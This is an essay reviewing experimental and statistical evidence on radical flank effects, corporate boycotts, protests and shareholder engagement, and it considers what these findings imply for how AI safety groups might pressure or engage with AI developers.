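In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain. A movement that depends on its radical wing for members or money could therefore end up weaker, even if its moderates become slightly more popular.

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, had already found losses of this kind in six experiments, three of them preregistered. They tested reactions to protests by animal rights, anti-abortion, anti-Trump and other movements, with tactics such as blocking highways and vandalising property. In all six, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, largely regardless of their politics or their prior views on the issue. In five of the six, they also supported its central cause less. People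 saw the extreme actions as immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and so identified with them less.

That loss of support for the cause is the most worrying result for a moderate group, because the group would have to defend a less popular idea. But later experiments have had mixed results on this question. Simpson and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *The activist's dilemma*, found no damage to people's wider views on animals or climate. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), an experiment by Nylund and colleagues found that extreme climate protests reduced support for the movement but raised concern about climate change. However, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that support for climate policies such as a carbon tax fell, and that it fell further when the protest was more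 extreme.

That last study also found no evidence that a more moderate climate group benefited. This counts against the positive effect, though a gain as small as the one Simpson and colleagues measured is easy to miss. An experiment comparing two conditions needs about 800 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small.

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues got mixed results from smaller samples in *The Radical Flank*, which tested how people responded to invented newspaper articles about protests. In a study with 485 participants about a British dispute over sustainable catering at a university, the presence of radicals increased support for the moderates. In a study with 455 participants about an American campaign against fracking, the radicals lost support instead. People in the fracking study who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics. If AI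 is similar, protests will most change the views of people who already worry about it, who are also the people moderate AI safety groups draw their donors and staff from.

### The motorway protests of November 2022

*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) examined how people responded to a real protest that they heard about amid other news, which experiments with invented groups can't do. From 7 to 11 November 2022, members of the British climate group Just Stop Oil climbed the gantries above the M25, London's orbital motorway, and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and arranged for the polling company YouGov to survey a nationally representative sample just before the protests. YouGov surveyed the same people again from 14 November, and 1,415 of the original 1,741 responded.

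The study did not randomise who heard about the protests, and it had no similar country without them for comparison. It found that the people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had risen most had also warmed most to Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.14 points more identification with Friends of the Earth and 0.09 points more support for it.

Campaigners usually cite a more striking number. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) says that support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7% of the British population, an increase of about two million people. The fund pays for disruptive climate protest, so it has an interest in the result. According to Social Change Lab's own account, those percentages measure support for the group's goals, and support for the group itself rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

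Either figure is a poor measure of the radical flank effect, because it includes the effects of everything else that happened in those two weeks. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by only 0.21 points. At 0.09 points of support per point of awareness, that predicts a rise in support of about 0.02 points, but average support rose by 0.06. Even if the link between awareness and support is entirely causal, rising awareness of the protesters explains only about a third of the increase.

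Much of the rest may have come from COP27, the United Nations climate summit, which ran from 6 to 18 November. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil went with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, which is hard to explain if the summit caused both the awareness and the support for Friends of the Earth. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that people who followed the news closely that fortnight heard more about both groups and warmed to the familiar charity for that reason. The survey questions also presented the two groups side by side, which may have sharpened the contrast.

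Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with lower support for climate policies among people who already felt distant from Friends of the Earth, and with higher support among those who felt close to it. This pattern was clear for overall levels of awareness but not for changes over the fortnight. Such polarisation would matter to AI safety groups that hope to keep the support of both American parties.

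Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, claiming it had won its demand for a ban on new North Sea oil and gas licences. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, a study of media coverage and opinion surveys, concluded that the group had not turned the public or policymakers against Britain's net zero policies. The group's effect on support for the climate movement was less clear.

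### People playing the part of companies

All of these studies measure public opinion, which may influence a company if it influences the company's customers or legislators. None recorded whether a company answered a letter or changed a policy. The internet privacy game in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* is the experiment here that comes closest to a company's decision. In that game, firms offered the friendly group more as the hostile group's threat grew.

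That finding is weaker than it appears. Baron, Neale and Rao asked each person playing a firm for offers at three levels of threat, then excluded anyone whose offer fell as the threat rose, on the grounds that the person had probably made a mistake or misunderstood the game. Some may have, but the rule would also have excluded players who offered less because the threat angered them. The experiment therefore can't show how common that reaction is, and it is the one that opponents of campaigning expect from executives.

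The players also did not negotiate. They read a briefing and chose alone, and the researchers later combined their choices by computer. The researchers said they designed the game to measure behaviour such as favouritism towards one firm, not to test their theory. It did suggest that radicals can help moderates without a contrast effect, since most of the players' choices depended little on how extreme they thought the groups were. But the briefing gave the players their payoffs in dollars, while executives facing a real campaign have to guess theirs.

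A better test would ask experienced managers to negotiate a safety policy with a moderate group, after telling a random half of them that a radical group was blocking their offices. It would record what they conceded and whether they agreed to a second meeting. Managers might concede more but refuse to meet again, which an opinion poll would not show.

### Whether people can tell AI safety groups apart

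These experiments concern other causes, so applying them to AI takes some judgement. Social Change Lab argued in a report on AI activism that social movements may be well suited to AI because the technology is developing so fast and affects so much. According to Transformer, the lab also said that most advocacy so far had been led by experts and cut off from the wider public. By contrast, the lab's panel survey on a week of motorway protests concerned a group that 87% of British adults said they had heard of even before that week. The lab thinks the positive effect may work best in large movements, where people can easily distinguish radicals from moderates.

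In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public sees them as clearly separate, but he doubts that it will in the case of AI safety. Most non-experts don't know the field's arguments or history, so a protest may be the first thing they hear about it. He expects opponents to then hold every moderate group responsible for what the protesters do. Shared funding makes this easier, because anyone who looks up the donors can connect a protest group to a policy institute. He says that senior American officials already watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice that they can trace to the field's major funders.

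The groups also draw on some of the same people. Leicht notes that MATS, a programme that trains people for careers in AI safety research, has begun directing some trainees into movement building. He wants funders to avoid such efforts and instead support groups with narrow aims, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

Leicht has a second objection, which would hold even if everyone could tell the groups apart. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and he thinks they did so partly because public opposition to the ban looked genuine. If professional organisers had stirred up that opposition beforehand, supporters of the ban could have called it manufactured.

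The experiments don't refute Leicht, because they gave the moderates the separate identity that he thinks AI safety groups lack. Two of the limits that Simpson and colleagues noted support him. Someone who sees a protest on the news may not come across a moderate institute until months later, and opponents of AI safety have the money to link radical and moderate groups in people's minds. Leading the Future, a network of political funds that supports candidates friendly to AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Transformer.

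Still, his argument is much stronger for some audiences than for others. The public could easily confuse PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race because their names are so similar. Officials who trace donations may know exactly which group is which and still distrust them all. But a developer's policy staff deal with outside groups as part of their job. They can learn how PauseAI differs from Stop AI, much as the companies in the GreenBiz survey had learned to tell long-established environmental groups apart. Guilt by association is therefore a bigger danger to lobbying than to private talks with companies, unless executives start to worry about how those talks will look to others.

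Moderates can also make the distinction clearer themselves. Simpson and colleagues suggest that a moderate group gains most by stressing how its tactics differ from the radicals'. For an AI safety group, that would mean publishing its rules on protest and its list of donors before anyone asks. Opponents could then no longer claim to have uncovered the financial links, though the links would remain.

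Richard Ngo is more concerned about how campaigning affects the people who work on AI safety. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he made the argument and acknowledged the conflict of interest, contrasted two futures for the field. In one, people remain absorbed in the technical problems and do good research because they enjoy it. In the other, activism shapes the field's culture, people hesitate to pay for ChatGPT because it feels like contributing to the problem, and some come to oppose useful research. He compared such people to environmentalists who reject nuclear power or carbon capture because it might make people feel better without solving the real problem. Ngo thought public advocacy for strong rules could be valuable, but he wanted people who call for a pause to find ways to limit the harm to the field's culture.

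One person replied to Ngo that the stories could just as easily go the other way, with researchers making too little progress in time while activists build coalitions and win laws. Ngo granted that climate activists had done well at getting money into renewable energy. But he thought alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, would be harder to speed up this way, because its progress is harder to measure and less limited by funding.

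Ngo's worry applies even if the public can tell the groups apart, because attitudes spread among colleagues and friends whatever outsiders think. The experiments don't test it, since their participants were onlookers rather than members of the movements. If he is right, changes in the moderates' own attitudes would damage dialogue with developers. A developer talks to outside researchers partly because they know the technical work and will judge it fairly, and it would have less reason to do so if they came to see its safety research as a distraction. Surveys tracking AI safety researchers' attitudes to the developers as the protests grew would test this better than polls of the public.

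## Statistical studies of campaigns and boycotts in other industries

Sociologists and management researchers have looked for patterns in how large American companies responded to hundreds of boycotts, protests and shareholder proposals, mostly from before 2010.

### Which boycotts win concessions

About a quarter of prominent boycotts win a concession. *Boycotts and the bottom line* (Kellogg School of Management, 2011) reports that rate for 133 boycotts from 1990 to 2005 that caught the attention of five national newspapers. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) found 210 boycotts of 300 large firms between 1993 and 2009, 22.4% of which ended in a concession.

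*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined which boycotts succeed, using boycotts that major newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, and this effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently declined. King concluded that boycotts influence companies mainly through the damage they could do to their reputations.

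King later tracked the share prices of the companies in the 133 boycotts. Shares fell by 0.5% on average after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7% for each day of national newspaper coverage after that. Shares in the companies that executives ranked as most admired did not fall at first, but boycotts of them got 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked companies. King therefore thinks highly regarded companies do better to concede early. This fits Scott Alexander's guess that shame would work best on the AI developers that care most about safety.

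*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) found that boycotts got more media coverage when they had demonstrations, celebrity endorsements or the backing of a large, formal organisation, but that none of these directly affected the target company's share price. A march outside an AI company may therefore matter mostly for how much press coverage it brings.

The 25% success rate depends heavily on what the boycotters wanted. The most common grievances in King's data were religious (23%), followed by racial discrimination (13%) and the environment (11%). Many of these demands were cheap to meet. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that it considered racist, and Toyota soon withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. Withdrawing an advertisement costs a company far less than delaying an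 AI model, so a campaign for a pause would probably succeed less often.

Companies can also respond without conceding. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television programmes it found offensive, the company bought newspaper advertisements defending its support for "traditional American values on television". An AI developer under similar pressure might publish an essay saying it takes safety seriously, without making the changes campaigners want.

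King has since wondered whether boycotts are becoming less effective. He told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that a company might do better to wait until media attention fades, now that activists on the left and the right are targeting more and more companies.

### Protests and share prices

King also describes an earlier study with Sarah Soule, in which they found that protests hurt a company's share price more when they gave investors unexpected information. They analysed 342 protests against listed companies that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. For each protest, they estimated how the shares would normally have moved with the market and compared this with how they actually moved from twenty days before the protest to five days after.

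Shares fell by 1% to 1.5% more than expected, depending on the method of averaging. When King and Soule left out companies that had other big news in those weeks, such as a merger or an earnings announcement, the fall was 0.4% to 1%. Even these smaller figures may overstate the effect of the protests, because something else, such as a dangerous product, can both prompt protests and worry investors.

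The subject of the protest made more difference than its size. Stock returns were about four percentage points lower when protesters raised labour issues than when they did not, and five to six points lower when they raised consumer issues. Neither the number of protesters nor the number of organisations behind them had a reliable effect. Companies that had been in the news a lot during the previous year lost less, probably because investors already knew about their problems.

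If these patterns still hold, safety protests should do little harm to investors in AI companies. The protesters are mostly concerned about a danger to the public, which is not a labour or consumer issue in the ordinary sense, and newspapers already write about the leading developers every day. Boycotts by paying customers or protests by the companies' own staff would be more likely to cost investors money.

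### Who asks, and how many companies they ask

Eesley and Lenox (2006), in *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, tried to explain why companies meet some demands and ignore others. They built a dataset of more than 600 cases involving secondary stakeholders, which are groups such as campaigners that have an interest in a company's conduct but no direct business with it. They argued that a demand's power, legitimacy and urgency depend on the combination of who is asking, what they want and which company they ask, so the same request could succeed at one company and fail at another.

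Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship's *What drives firm response to stakeholders* (2014) reports that companies respond more to groups with more money and to requests on issues the public regards as legitimate. Money may matter because it lets a group keep a campaign going, as the Rainforest Action Network did against Mitsubishi. But richer groups may also be better at choosing requests that companies will accept, in which case the money itself would not explain the response.

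According to the same brief, companies are also more likely to agree when a group targets several of them at once. This supports the reasoning behind conditional pledges.

Campaigns can also lead some untargeted companies to regulate themselves after they see activists attack others in their industry, though reactions vary. Counting only the concessions made by direct targets would then understate what a campaign achieved. This influence would also make later comparisons between targeted and untargeted companies harder, because the untargeted companies would no longer show what happens without a campaign.

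### How pressure can lead to dialogue

The best statistical evidence that pressure can lead to dialogue comes from McDonnell and colleagues. They followed 300 companies from 1993 to 2009 to see whether those that activists challenge become more or less willing to deal with later activists. They picked the companies at random from those that had been in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms.

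For decades, activists accused Nike of using sweatshop labour, and Nike answered that it did not own the factories. After protests at more than 40 universities that held contracts with the company, Nike adopted a code of conduct for its factories in 1999 and audited them more than 600 times over the next five years. In 2001 it began publishing an annual report on its social responsibility and set up a board committee on the subject with four independent directors. Over twenty years, it agreed to all but two of its shareholders' proposals on social issues.

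McDonnell and colleagues call such reports and committees social management devices. They think companies adopt them to protect their image, but that the devices then make later demands harder to refuse. A report gives critics information, and the staff who write it must follow the issues it covers. Directors on the committee have a reason to listen to critics because they may be blamed if something goes wrong.

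McDonnell and colleagues measured a company's receptiveness by its responses to shareholder proposals on social issues. A company can agree to a proposal, in which case the shareholder withdraws it; let it go to a vote; or ask the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for permission to leave it off the ballot. In 2001 Mead Corporation got permission to exclude a proposal on environmental risk. Gillette received a proposal on the same subject in 2003 and agreed to it, though it could probably have excluded it.

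If P is the number of proposals that a company agreed to in a year, N the number it challenged and V the number it received, its score is

(P² − PN) / V² if P is larger than N, and

(PN − N²) / V² if N is larger than P.

The score runs from −1, for a company that challenges every proposal, to 1, for a company that agrees to every proposal. It is zero if the company challenges as many proposals as it agrees to. A company that receives five proposals, agrees to three, challenges one and lets one go to a vote scores (9 − 3) / 25, or 0.24. If it challenges three and agrees to one, it scores −0.24.

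The first part of the analysis tested whether challenges (boycotts and shareholder proposals combined) led companies to adopt the devices. Each extra challenge raised a company's odds of starting to publish a report the next year by about 16%, and its odds of setting up a committee by about 26%. The evidence for reports is weaker, because that estimate is 1.9 times its standard error, slightly below the 1.96 that researchers usually require for statistical significance.

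These effects are also small in absolute terms. Only one or two companies in a hundred took either step in a typical year, so one more challenge raised the chance by roughly a quarter of a percentage point. Repeated pressure could add up to more, as it did at Nike, but a single campaign would rarely lead a company to take either step.

In the second part, McDonnell and colleagues matched each of 77 companies that began reporting and 44 that set up committees with a company that had been about equally likely to do so but did not. They then measured how each group's receptivity changed from the year before adoption to the year after.

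| Device adopted | Change at comparison companies | Change at adopting companies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | −0.166 | +0.066 | 0.232 |
| Board committee | −0.126 | +0.135 | 0.261 |
| Either | −0.147 | +0.085 | 0.232 |

A difference of 0.23 is fairly large, at about half a standard deviation, and a similar gap remained four years later. But more than half of it arose because the comparison companies became less receptive. The adopting companies' scores hardly changed on a scale from −1 to 1. This suggests that the devices mostly kept companies from becoming less receptive while similar companies did.

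This study supports the view that dialogue follows pressure from campaigners. A boycott may win nothing for the group that runs it, but still lead the company to set up a committee that deals more willingly with the next group. If AI companies behave similarly, judging a protest by whether the company met its demands would miss its most useful effect, which may be to help moderates who arrive years later and had nothing to do with the protest.

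However, most of the pressure in this study was not very hostile. Shareholder proposals outnumbered boycotts by more than seven to one, and the data included no blockades or marches. When McDonnell and colleagues analyzed boycotts and proposals separately, boycotts were associated with new committees and proposals with new reports. Each boycott was associated with about 65% higher odds of a new committee, but in a model that predicted committees and reports together, that link could have been due to chance.

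*Through the Mud or in the Boardroom* (Eesley, Decelles and Lenox, 2021) offers a possible reason for the split. It found that protests and boycotts are associated with media attention, while lawsuits and shareholder votes are associated with investors seeing a company as risky. A company worried about headlines may want directors who can deal with its critics, whereas one worried about investors may want to publish reassuring information.

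McDonnell and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether pressure makes companies defensive. Among the matched companies, the number of recent challenges had almost no effect on receptivity after controlling for lasting differences between companies. If companies usually responded defensively, receptivity should have fallen. The test is limited because proposals again made up most of the challenges and the analysis already controlled for the new devices.

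### Whether the new bodies are for show

A new committee can be the equivalent of safetywashing. McDonnell and colleagues accept that companies may at first intend such devices as symbolic gestures, but argue that the devices have real consequences anyway. In their data, no company that adopted a device later gave it up.

However, McDonnell and colleagues found no significant difference between companies that adopted a device and the matched companies in how much they improved on an independent rating of social responsibility. They used this result to argue that the devices themselves, rather than a general turn towards responsibility, had made companies more receptive. But it also suggests that companies became more receptive without treating workers or the environment any better.

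The rating is too crude to show whether companies really improved. It is the number of a company's listed strengths minus the number of its listed weaknesses, and the researchers had to estimate it for more than a quarter of the observations. They left that question to later work.

Receptivity could also be partly for show. A company's score improves when a shareholder withdraws a proposal, whether the company promised a major change or a short paragraph in next year's report, and whether or not it kept the promise. An AI developer could score well on a similar measure by agreeing to every meeting request without changing anything about its models.

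Companies can also influence activists. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that activists who build relationships with a company's committee may become less radical and soften their demands. Their study followed only the companies, so it can't show how often this happens. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has a similar worry about AI safety groups that work with developers.

Companies may also become less open over time. McDonnell and colleagues mention evidence that companies were excluding more proposals by the end of the period, and wonder whether receptive companies had attracted so many proposals that they began to restrict access again.

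At an AI developer, a new committee's membership and powers would therefore matter more than its existence. The statistical studies count a committee of independent directors that can see test results and delay a release the same as one that meets twice a year to approve a report, but only the first would give outsiders someone worth talking to.

### When companies work with their critics

Some companies go beyond setting up a committee and partner with an activist group. The Staples case showed that it is uncertain whether this reduces attacks by other groups.

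In *Ripple effects*, Odziemkowska and McDonnell (2024) studied records of conflict and cooperation between companies and 136 environmental groups. They found that collaborating with one group also reduced lawsuits, protests and similar attacks from others. They argue that because activist groups share networks and identities, a partnership with one changes how the others see the company.

A simple comparison could not have established this, since activist groups may prefer to work with companies that are already easy to get on with. Odziemkowska and McDonnell therefore used differences in companies' and groups' willingness to collaborate that they assumed were unrelated to the conflict between them. Their conclusion depends on that assumption, but the design is stronger than matching companies on size and performance.

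The finding makes dialogue more attractive to companies, because an agreement with moderates somewhat reduces conflict with other groups. For campaigners, though, the partnership may weaken the pressure that led the company to negotiate, possibly before it has carried out its side of the agreement. A moderate AI safety group could reduce this risk by agreeing to work with a developer for a limited time and renewing only if the developer had kept its promises.

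The calming effect probably depends on how close the groups are. Environmental organisations have worked alongside each other for decades, but Stop AI's founders fell out with PauseAI. A group that regards cooperation with developers as a betrayal may have no reason to stop protesting when a research institute signs an agreement with one.

Partnerships that follow a conflict may also be less productive. In *How Social Movements Catalyze Firm Innovation*, Odziemkowska and Zhu (2025) found that both pressure and cooperation on climate issues led large American companies to invent more, as measured by patents. Pressure led to more inventions close to what a company already knew, probably by getting managers to pay attention, while cooperation led to inventions that drew on more distant knowledge.

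When cooperation came after conflict, both effects were smaller. Odziemkowska and Zhu suggest that companies under attack may want a partner more for its reputation than for what it can teach them. If so, pressure makes companies more willing to talk, but for a worse reason. An AI developer that invited safety researchers in after bad press might make less use of their advice than one that invited them out of curiosity.

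This finding complicates the case for applying pressure first without refuting it. Patents measure invention, and much of what AI safety groups ask for requires very little of it. A developer can publish its test results or promise to notify outsiders before a release without learning anything new. A loss of invention would matter more for joint research on difficult problems, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

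Companies that want to work with an activist group may not find a willing one. In her dissertation, *The Allies Of Others*, Odziemkowska argues that relations among activist groups limit how a company can respond to a conflict, because some responses require a group's cooperation. Campaigners often find it useful to divide an industry into allies and enemies, and a group that works with an enemy risks criticism from its peers for undermining them. A campaign could therefore make an AI developer more willing to cooperate but moderate groups less willing to work with it.

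Odziemkowska (2022) points out in *Frenemies* that companies and non-profits depend on different audiences for money and approval, and that those audiences may dislike seeing the two work together. Later events can make the association worse. McDonnell, Odziemkowska and Pontikes (2021) studied this risk after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when environmental groups that had worked with oil companies were associated with an industry in disgrace.

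### How the choice of targets distorts the results

The results of all these studies depend on which companies campaigners chose to press and which cases were recorded. King's data, for example, leave out boycotts that no newspaper reported. Suppose campaigners start 400 boycotts and national newspapers report 100 of them. If 25 of the reported boycotts and 15 of the unreported ones succeed, the overall success rate is 10%, but the rate calculated from newspaper reports is 25%. These figures are invented, but unreported boycotts probably do fail more often, because press coverage seems to be a large part of why boycotts succeed.

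The link between coverage and success has a similar problem. Journalists may write more about a boycott because the company looks ready to give in, and a concession is news. Some of the coverage would then result from success rather than cause it. King's finding that attention mattered more after a company's reputation had fallen is harder to explain this way, though journalists may also find a struggling company more interesting.

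Campaigners' choice of targets can make pressure look harmful. In McDonnell and colleagues' data, companies that mostly fought shareholder proposals faced an average of 0.22 boycotts and 1.46 proposals a year, while receptive companies faced 0.08 and 0.63. But the hostile companies were also larger and more often in the news, which attracts campaigners whatever a company's attitude, and some campaigners may have pressed them harder because they refused to talk. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that activists made these companies hostile.

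Statistical corrections remove only part of this distortion. King and Soule estimated how likely each company was to face a protest and found that adjusting for it barely changed their results. McDonnell and colleagues looked for factors that affected a company's decision to adopt a committee or report only by changing how often activists challenged it. They used boycotts and proposals from earlier years, along with concerns about the company's human rights record. These hardly meet the condition, because an earlier boycott may itself have persuaded the company to set up a committee.

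A related weakness of matching is that it can pair companies by size, performance and media coverage, but not by their leaders' attitudes. A new chief executive who wanted better relations with critics might set up a committee and also settle more shareholder proposals. Researchers would then wrongly attribute the additional settlements to the committee rather than to the change of leadership. This problem would be worse in any similar study of AI developers, because there are few of them and their founders are unusually influential.

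A better study would start with a list of companies that campaigners were considering, and the campaigners would choose at random which to pressure first. Campaign groups with more possible targets than staff would lose little by doing this. It would work for the hundreds of businesses that buy AI systems, but there are too few AI developers to learn much about them this way.

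## Statistical studies of private investor dialogue

Studies of boycotts and protests rely mainly on newspapers, which miss most of what investors and companies say to each other. Some researchers studying this private dialogue have instead obtained investors' own files, which record letters, calls and meetings that outsiders never heard about. However, the investors usually helped decide what counted as success.

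### From a first letter to a sale of shares

An engagement usually begins with a letter or an email and moves on to calls and meetings with senior managers. A draft of *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2012) describes the engagements of one of the world's hundred largest asset managers. The asset manager classed a contact as "Raising Awareness" if it only warned the company about a problem, and as a "Request for Change" if it asked the company to do something specific. If the company then improved, the asset manager recorded a milestone, on average a year after the first contact. The files contained 2,465 warnings, 2,149 requests and 405 milestones.

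An investor whose private talks with a company fail can escalate by filing a shareholder proposal, voting against the re-election of directors or selling its shares. Selling generally comes last, because an investor without shares can no longer vote or file proposals, and executives have less reason to talk to it.

Filing a proposal gives the talks a deadline. A company that wants to avoid a vote at its next annual meeting can offer part of what the proposal asks for in return for a withdrawal. McDonnell and colleagues therefore counted withdrawn proposals as agreements, which is reasonable but not always correct, since an investor may also withdraw to avoid an embarrassingly low vote. Settlements also distort the voting record, because most proposals that reach a vote are those on which talks failed or never took place.

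The threat of a shareholder proposal has become weaker. Support for climate proposals has fallen in recent years, and the investment firms BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have pulled back from them, according to *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026). Most proposals fail, and a company that expects a low vote has little reason to offer much in private. Shareholder campaigns still win some changes in how companies are run, though. For example, they helped persuade Netflix to make its directors stand for re-election every year.

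### One asset manager's results

*Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) uses an asset manager's files to study 2,152 series of contacts with 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. About 18% succeeded. Success took nearly a year and a half on average, though half of the successes came within a year.

| | Environmental and social issues | Corporate governance |
|---|---|---|
| Series of contacts | 1,252 | 900 |
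| Success rate | 13% | 24% |
| Average contacts per series | 3.7 | 2.2 |

AI safety is more like the issues in the first column, because it mostly concerns harm to people outside the company. The manager had to try harder on those issues and succeeded about half as often. Companies were more likely to agree if they cared about their reputation, could afford to change and had plenty of room for improvement. A company that had agreed to one request was also more likely to agree to the next, which supports the view that good relations build up over time. But some companies may just be easier to persuade, in which case the first success did not cause the second.

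The 18% isn't comparable with the success rate of about a quarter for boycotts, because that rate excludes boycotts that no national newspaper covered. The investors and boycotters also asked for different things.

Karakaş and colleagues also found that, in the year after the first contact, shares in companies that agreed to a request rose 7.1% more than shares in companies of similar size. Companies that refused saw no clear change, so refusing a private request seems to have cost them little in the stock market. This suggests that companies agreed because the request was cheap or good for business, rather than because they feared investors. As with the boycotts, a success rate based on such requests would overstate the chance that a developer would agree to delay a profitable AI model.

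The share prices do not prove that agreeing made companies more valuable. The companies that agreed also had more capacity to change, so they might have done better anyway.

### Who defined success, and what came before the letter

The asset manager recorded the milestones itself. It promoted itself as a responsible investor, so it had a reason to record improvements generously, although it had no obvious reason to record so many failures. Success rates differ widely between investors. The same manager's engagements around the world from 2007 to 2020 succeeded 19.9% of the time, compared with 59% in a European manager's records for 2005 to 2014. A gap this large probably comes more from what each investor asked for and counted as success than from skill.

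A milestone also doesn't show that the investor caused the change. The 2012 draft of the study describes three contacts between the asset manager and a well-known technology company about the company's environmental record. The company then announced a plan to take back and recycle its products, and the manager recorded a milestone. But Dimson and colleagues searched the news and found that public events, including a demand from Greenpeace that the company become greener, had triggered the first contact. The change that the manager recorded as a success of private dialogue may therefore have resulted from Greenpeace's campaign, or from both together.

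Supporters of campaigning would expect cases like this one, but the study can't show how common they are. It says private contacts were not expected to be less effective than those triggered by public events, but it did not test this. It compared companies the manager contacted with companies the manager did not, and successes with failures, but not quiet talks with talks backed by public escalation.

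Even a direct comparison of talks and shareholder proposals could mislead, because investors tend to escalate only after talks have failed. Suppose an investor writes to 100 companies and 40 agree to its requests. It then files proposals at the other 60, and 15 of those agree. Proposals look less effective than talks, with a success rate of 25% rather than 40%, but the 15 companies had not agreed through talks alone. To estimate how many of them would have agreed anyway, the investor would have to file proposals at a randomly chosen subset of the 60.

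Private dialogue also carried an implicit threat, because the asset manager could vote against a company's management or exclude the company from its portfolios, and the managers it met presumably knew this. The results show what polite requests achieve when they come from a large shareholder, and most AI safety groups are in a weaker position.

### Why investors work together

Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2026) recall in *Coordinated Engagements* that the asset manager succeeded in 45.2% of the environmental and social engagements it undertook with others and 2.8% of those it undertook alone. Its partners were other investors and other interested groups. Together with the overall success rate of 13%, these figures imply that about a quarter of the engagements were joint and that they produced more than four-fifths of the successes. The gap may not be due to teamwork alone, because partners may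 have preferred to join when a company already seemed likely to agree.

Investors have a financial reason to leave talks with a company to someone else, which economists call the free-rider problem. Suppose 26 investors each own 0.2% of a company, and a better safety policy would raise its value by $100 million. Each would gain $200,000, for a total of $5.2 million. If the talks cost $500,000, the group should hold them, but no investor would pay for them alone.

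Dimson and colleagues studied 31 joint engagement projects organised by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a network of investors founded with United Nations support. The projects began between 2007 and 2015 and involved 224 investment organisations and 960 companies in 63 countries. In the early projects, all the investors had the same duties. PRI began appointing lead investors in 2010 and did so in nearly all projects from mid-2012. The lead investor did most of the work, and the others contributed their names and some resources. An average engagement lasted about two years and involved 26 investors, only two of them from the company's own country. Most engagements were private.

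Of the 1,077 engagements with a recorded result, 52.7% succeeded. Having a lead investor raised the success rate by 23% to 31%. These figures are probably percentage points, because Dimson (2025) said in slides on *Coordinated Engagements* that a lead investor raised the rate by half.

Leaders did better if they came from the same country as the company, particularly where outsiders struggled to get reliable information about companies. A good reputation also helped. These findings suggest that dialogue depends on knowing the company and being believed, which supports the worry that hostility could damage it. However, the study did not examine what happened to these relationships when someone else attacked the company.

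PRI decided which projects had leaders, so the result does not merely reflect able investors volunteering for easy cases. But most projects with leaders came later than those without. Dimson and colleagues checked whether investors had just got better with practice and thought it unlikely. Companies may still have become more open to environmental and social requests over that time, which could explain part of the gap.

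PRI and the investors set the criteria for success in each project, often using a scorecard on a company's policies and disclosures, and any rise in the score counted as success, however small. Every engagement succeeded in a project on companies' climate lobbying, which Dimson and colleagues attribute to worldwide support for limiting global warming. None succeeded in a project on forests, because the companies lacked the data that the reporting framework required. Neither success rate is a good measure of the quality of the dialogue.

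The largest project consisted of congratulatory letters, and PRI did not assess whether they achieved anything. A comparison with similar companies that got no letter would have tested Johnston's advice to praise companies that are ahead of their competitors.

Investment firms also attracted more client money after successful engagements, especially if they had led them. This gives firms a reason to lead engagements rather than free-ride, but also to choose companies that are likely to agree.

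### Climate Action 100+

Climate Action 100+ is the largest attempt to combine joint dialogue with public scoring. Its more than 600 investor members press some of the world's biggest corporate emitters to put their boards in charge of climate risk, report on it in a standard format and cut emissions. Since 2021 it has graded the companies publicly against its Net Zero Company Benchmark. It does not tell members how to vote, but their staff consult the benchmark when deciding, according to ISS-Corporate's *Climate Action 100+*.

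The companies have formally done much of what the investors asked. Climate Action 100+'s *Progress Update 2025* (2026) reports that 91% have shown that their boards oversee climate risk, 81% have committed to standard disclosures and 80% have set a target for cutting emissions at some point between 2036 and 2050. Progress has been much slower on measures that cost more. IPE, a publication for pension investors, reported limited progress in aligning companies' spending with the Paris climate agreement. Holder, in an article on *Climate Action 100+*, found that few of the companies had credible strategies for reaching net zero, the point at which they add no more greenhouse gas to the air than they remove.

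The bargaining models would predict this from moderate pressure. A board can take on oversight of climate risk at almost no cost, and the executives who set a target for 2050 will have retired before anyone can hold them to it, but closing a profitable plant costs money now. A benchmark for AI companies would therefore need to score what they do with their models and money separately from what they publish.

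The percentages cover only the companies on the initiative's list. Many other companies were making climate promises in the same years, so the percentages don't show how much of the change the investors caused.

The initiative has also lost members, though other investors have joined. IPE counted 71 departures since June 2023. Of these, 45 were voluntary, mostly by American firms, and 26 were administrative, for example after mergers. State Street, PIMCO and the asset management arms of JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs left, and BlackRock moved its membership to an affiliate outside the United States.

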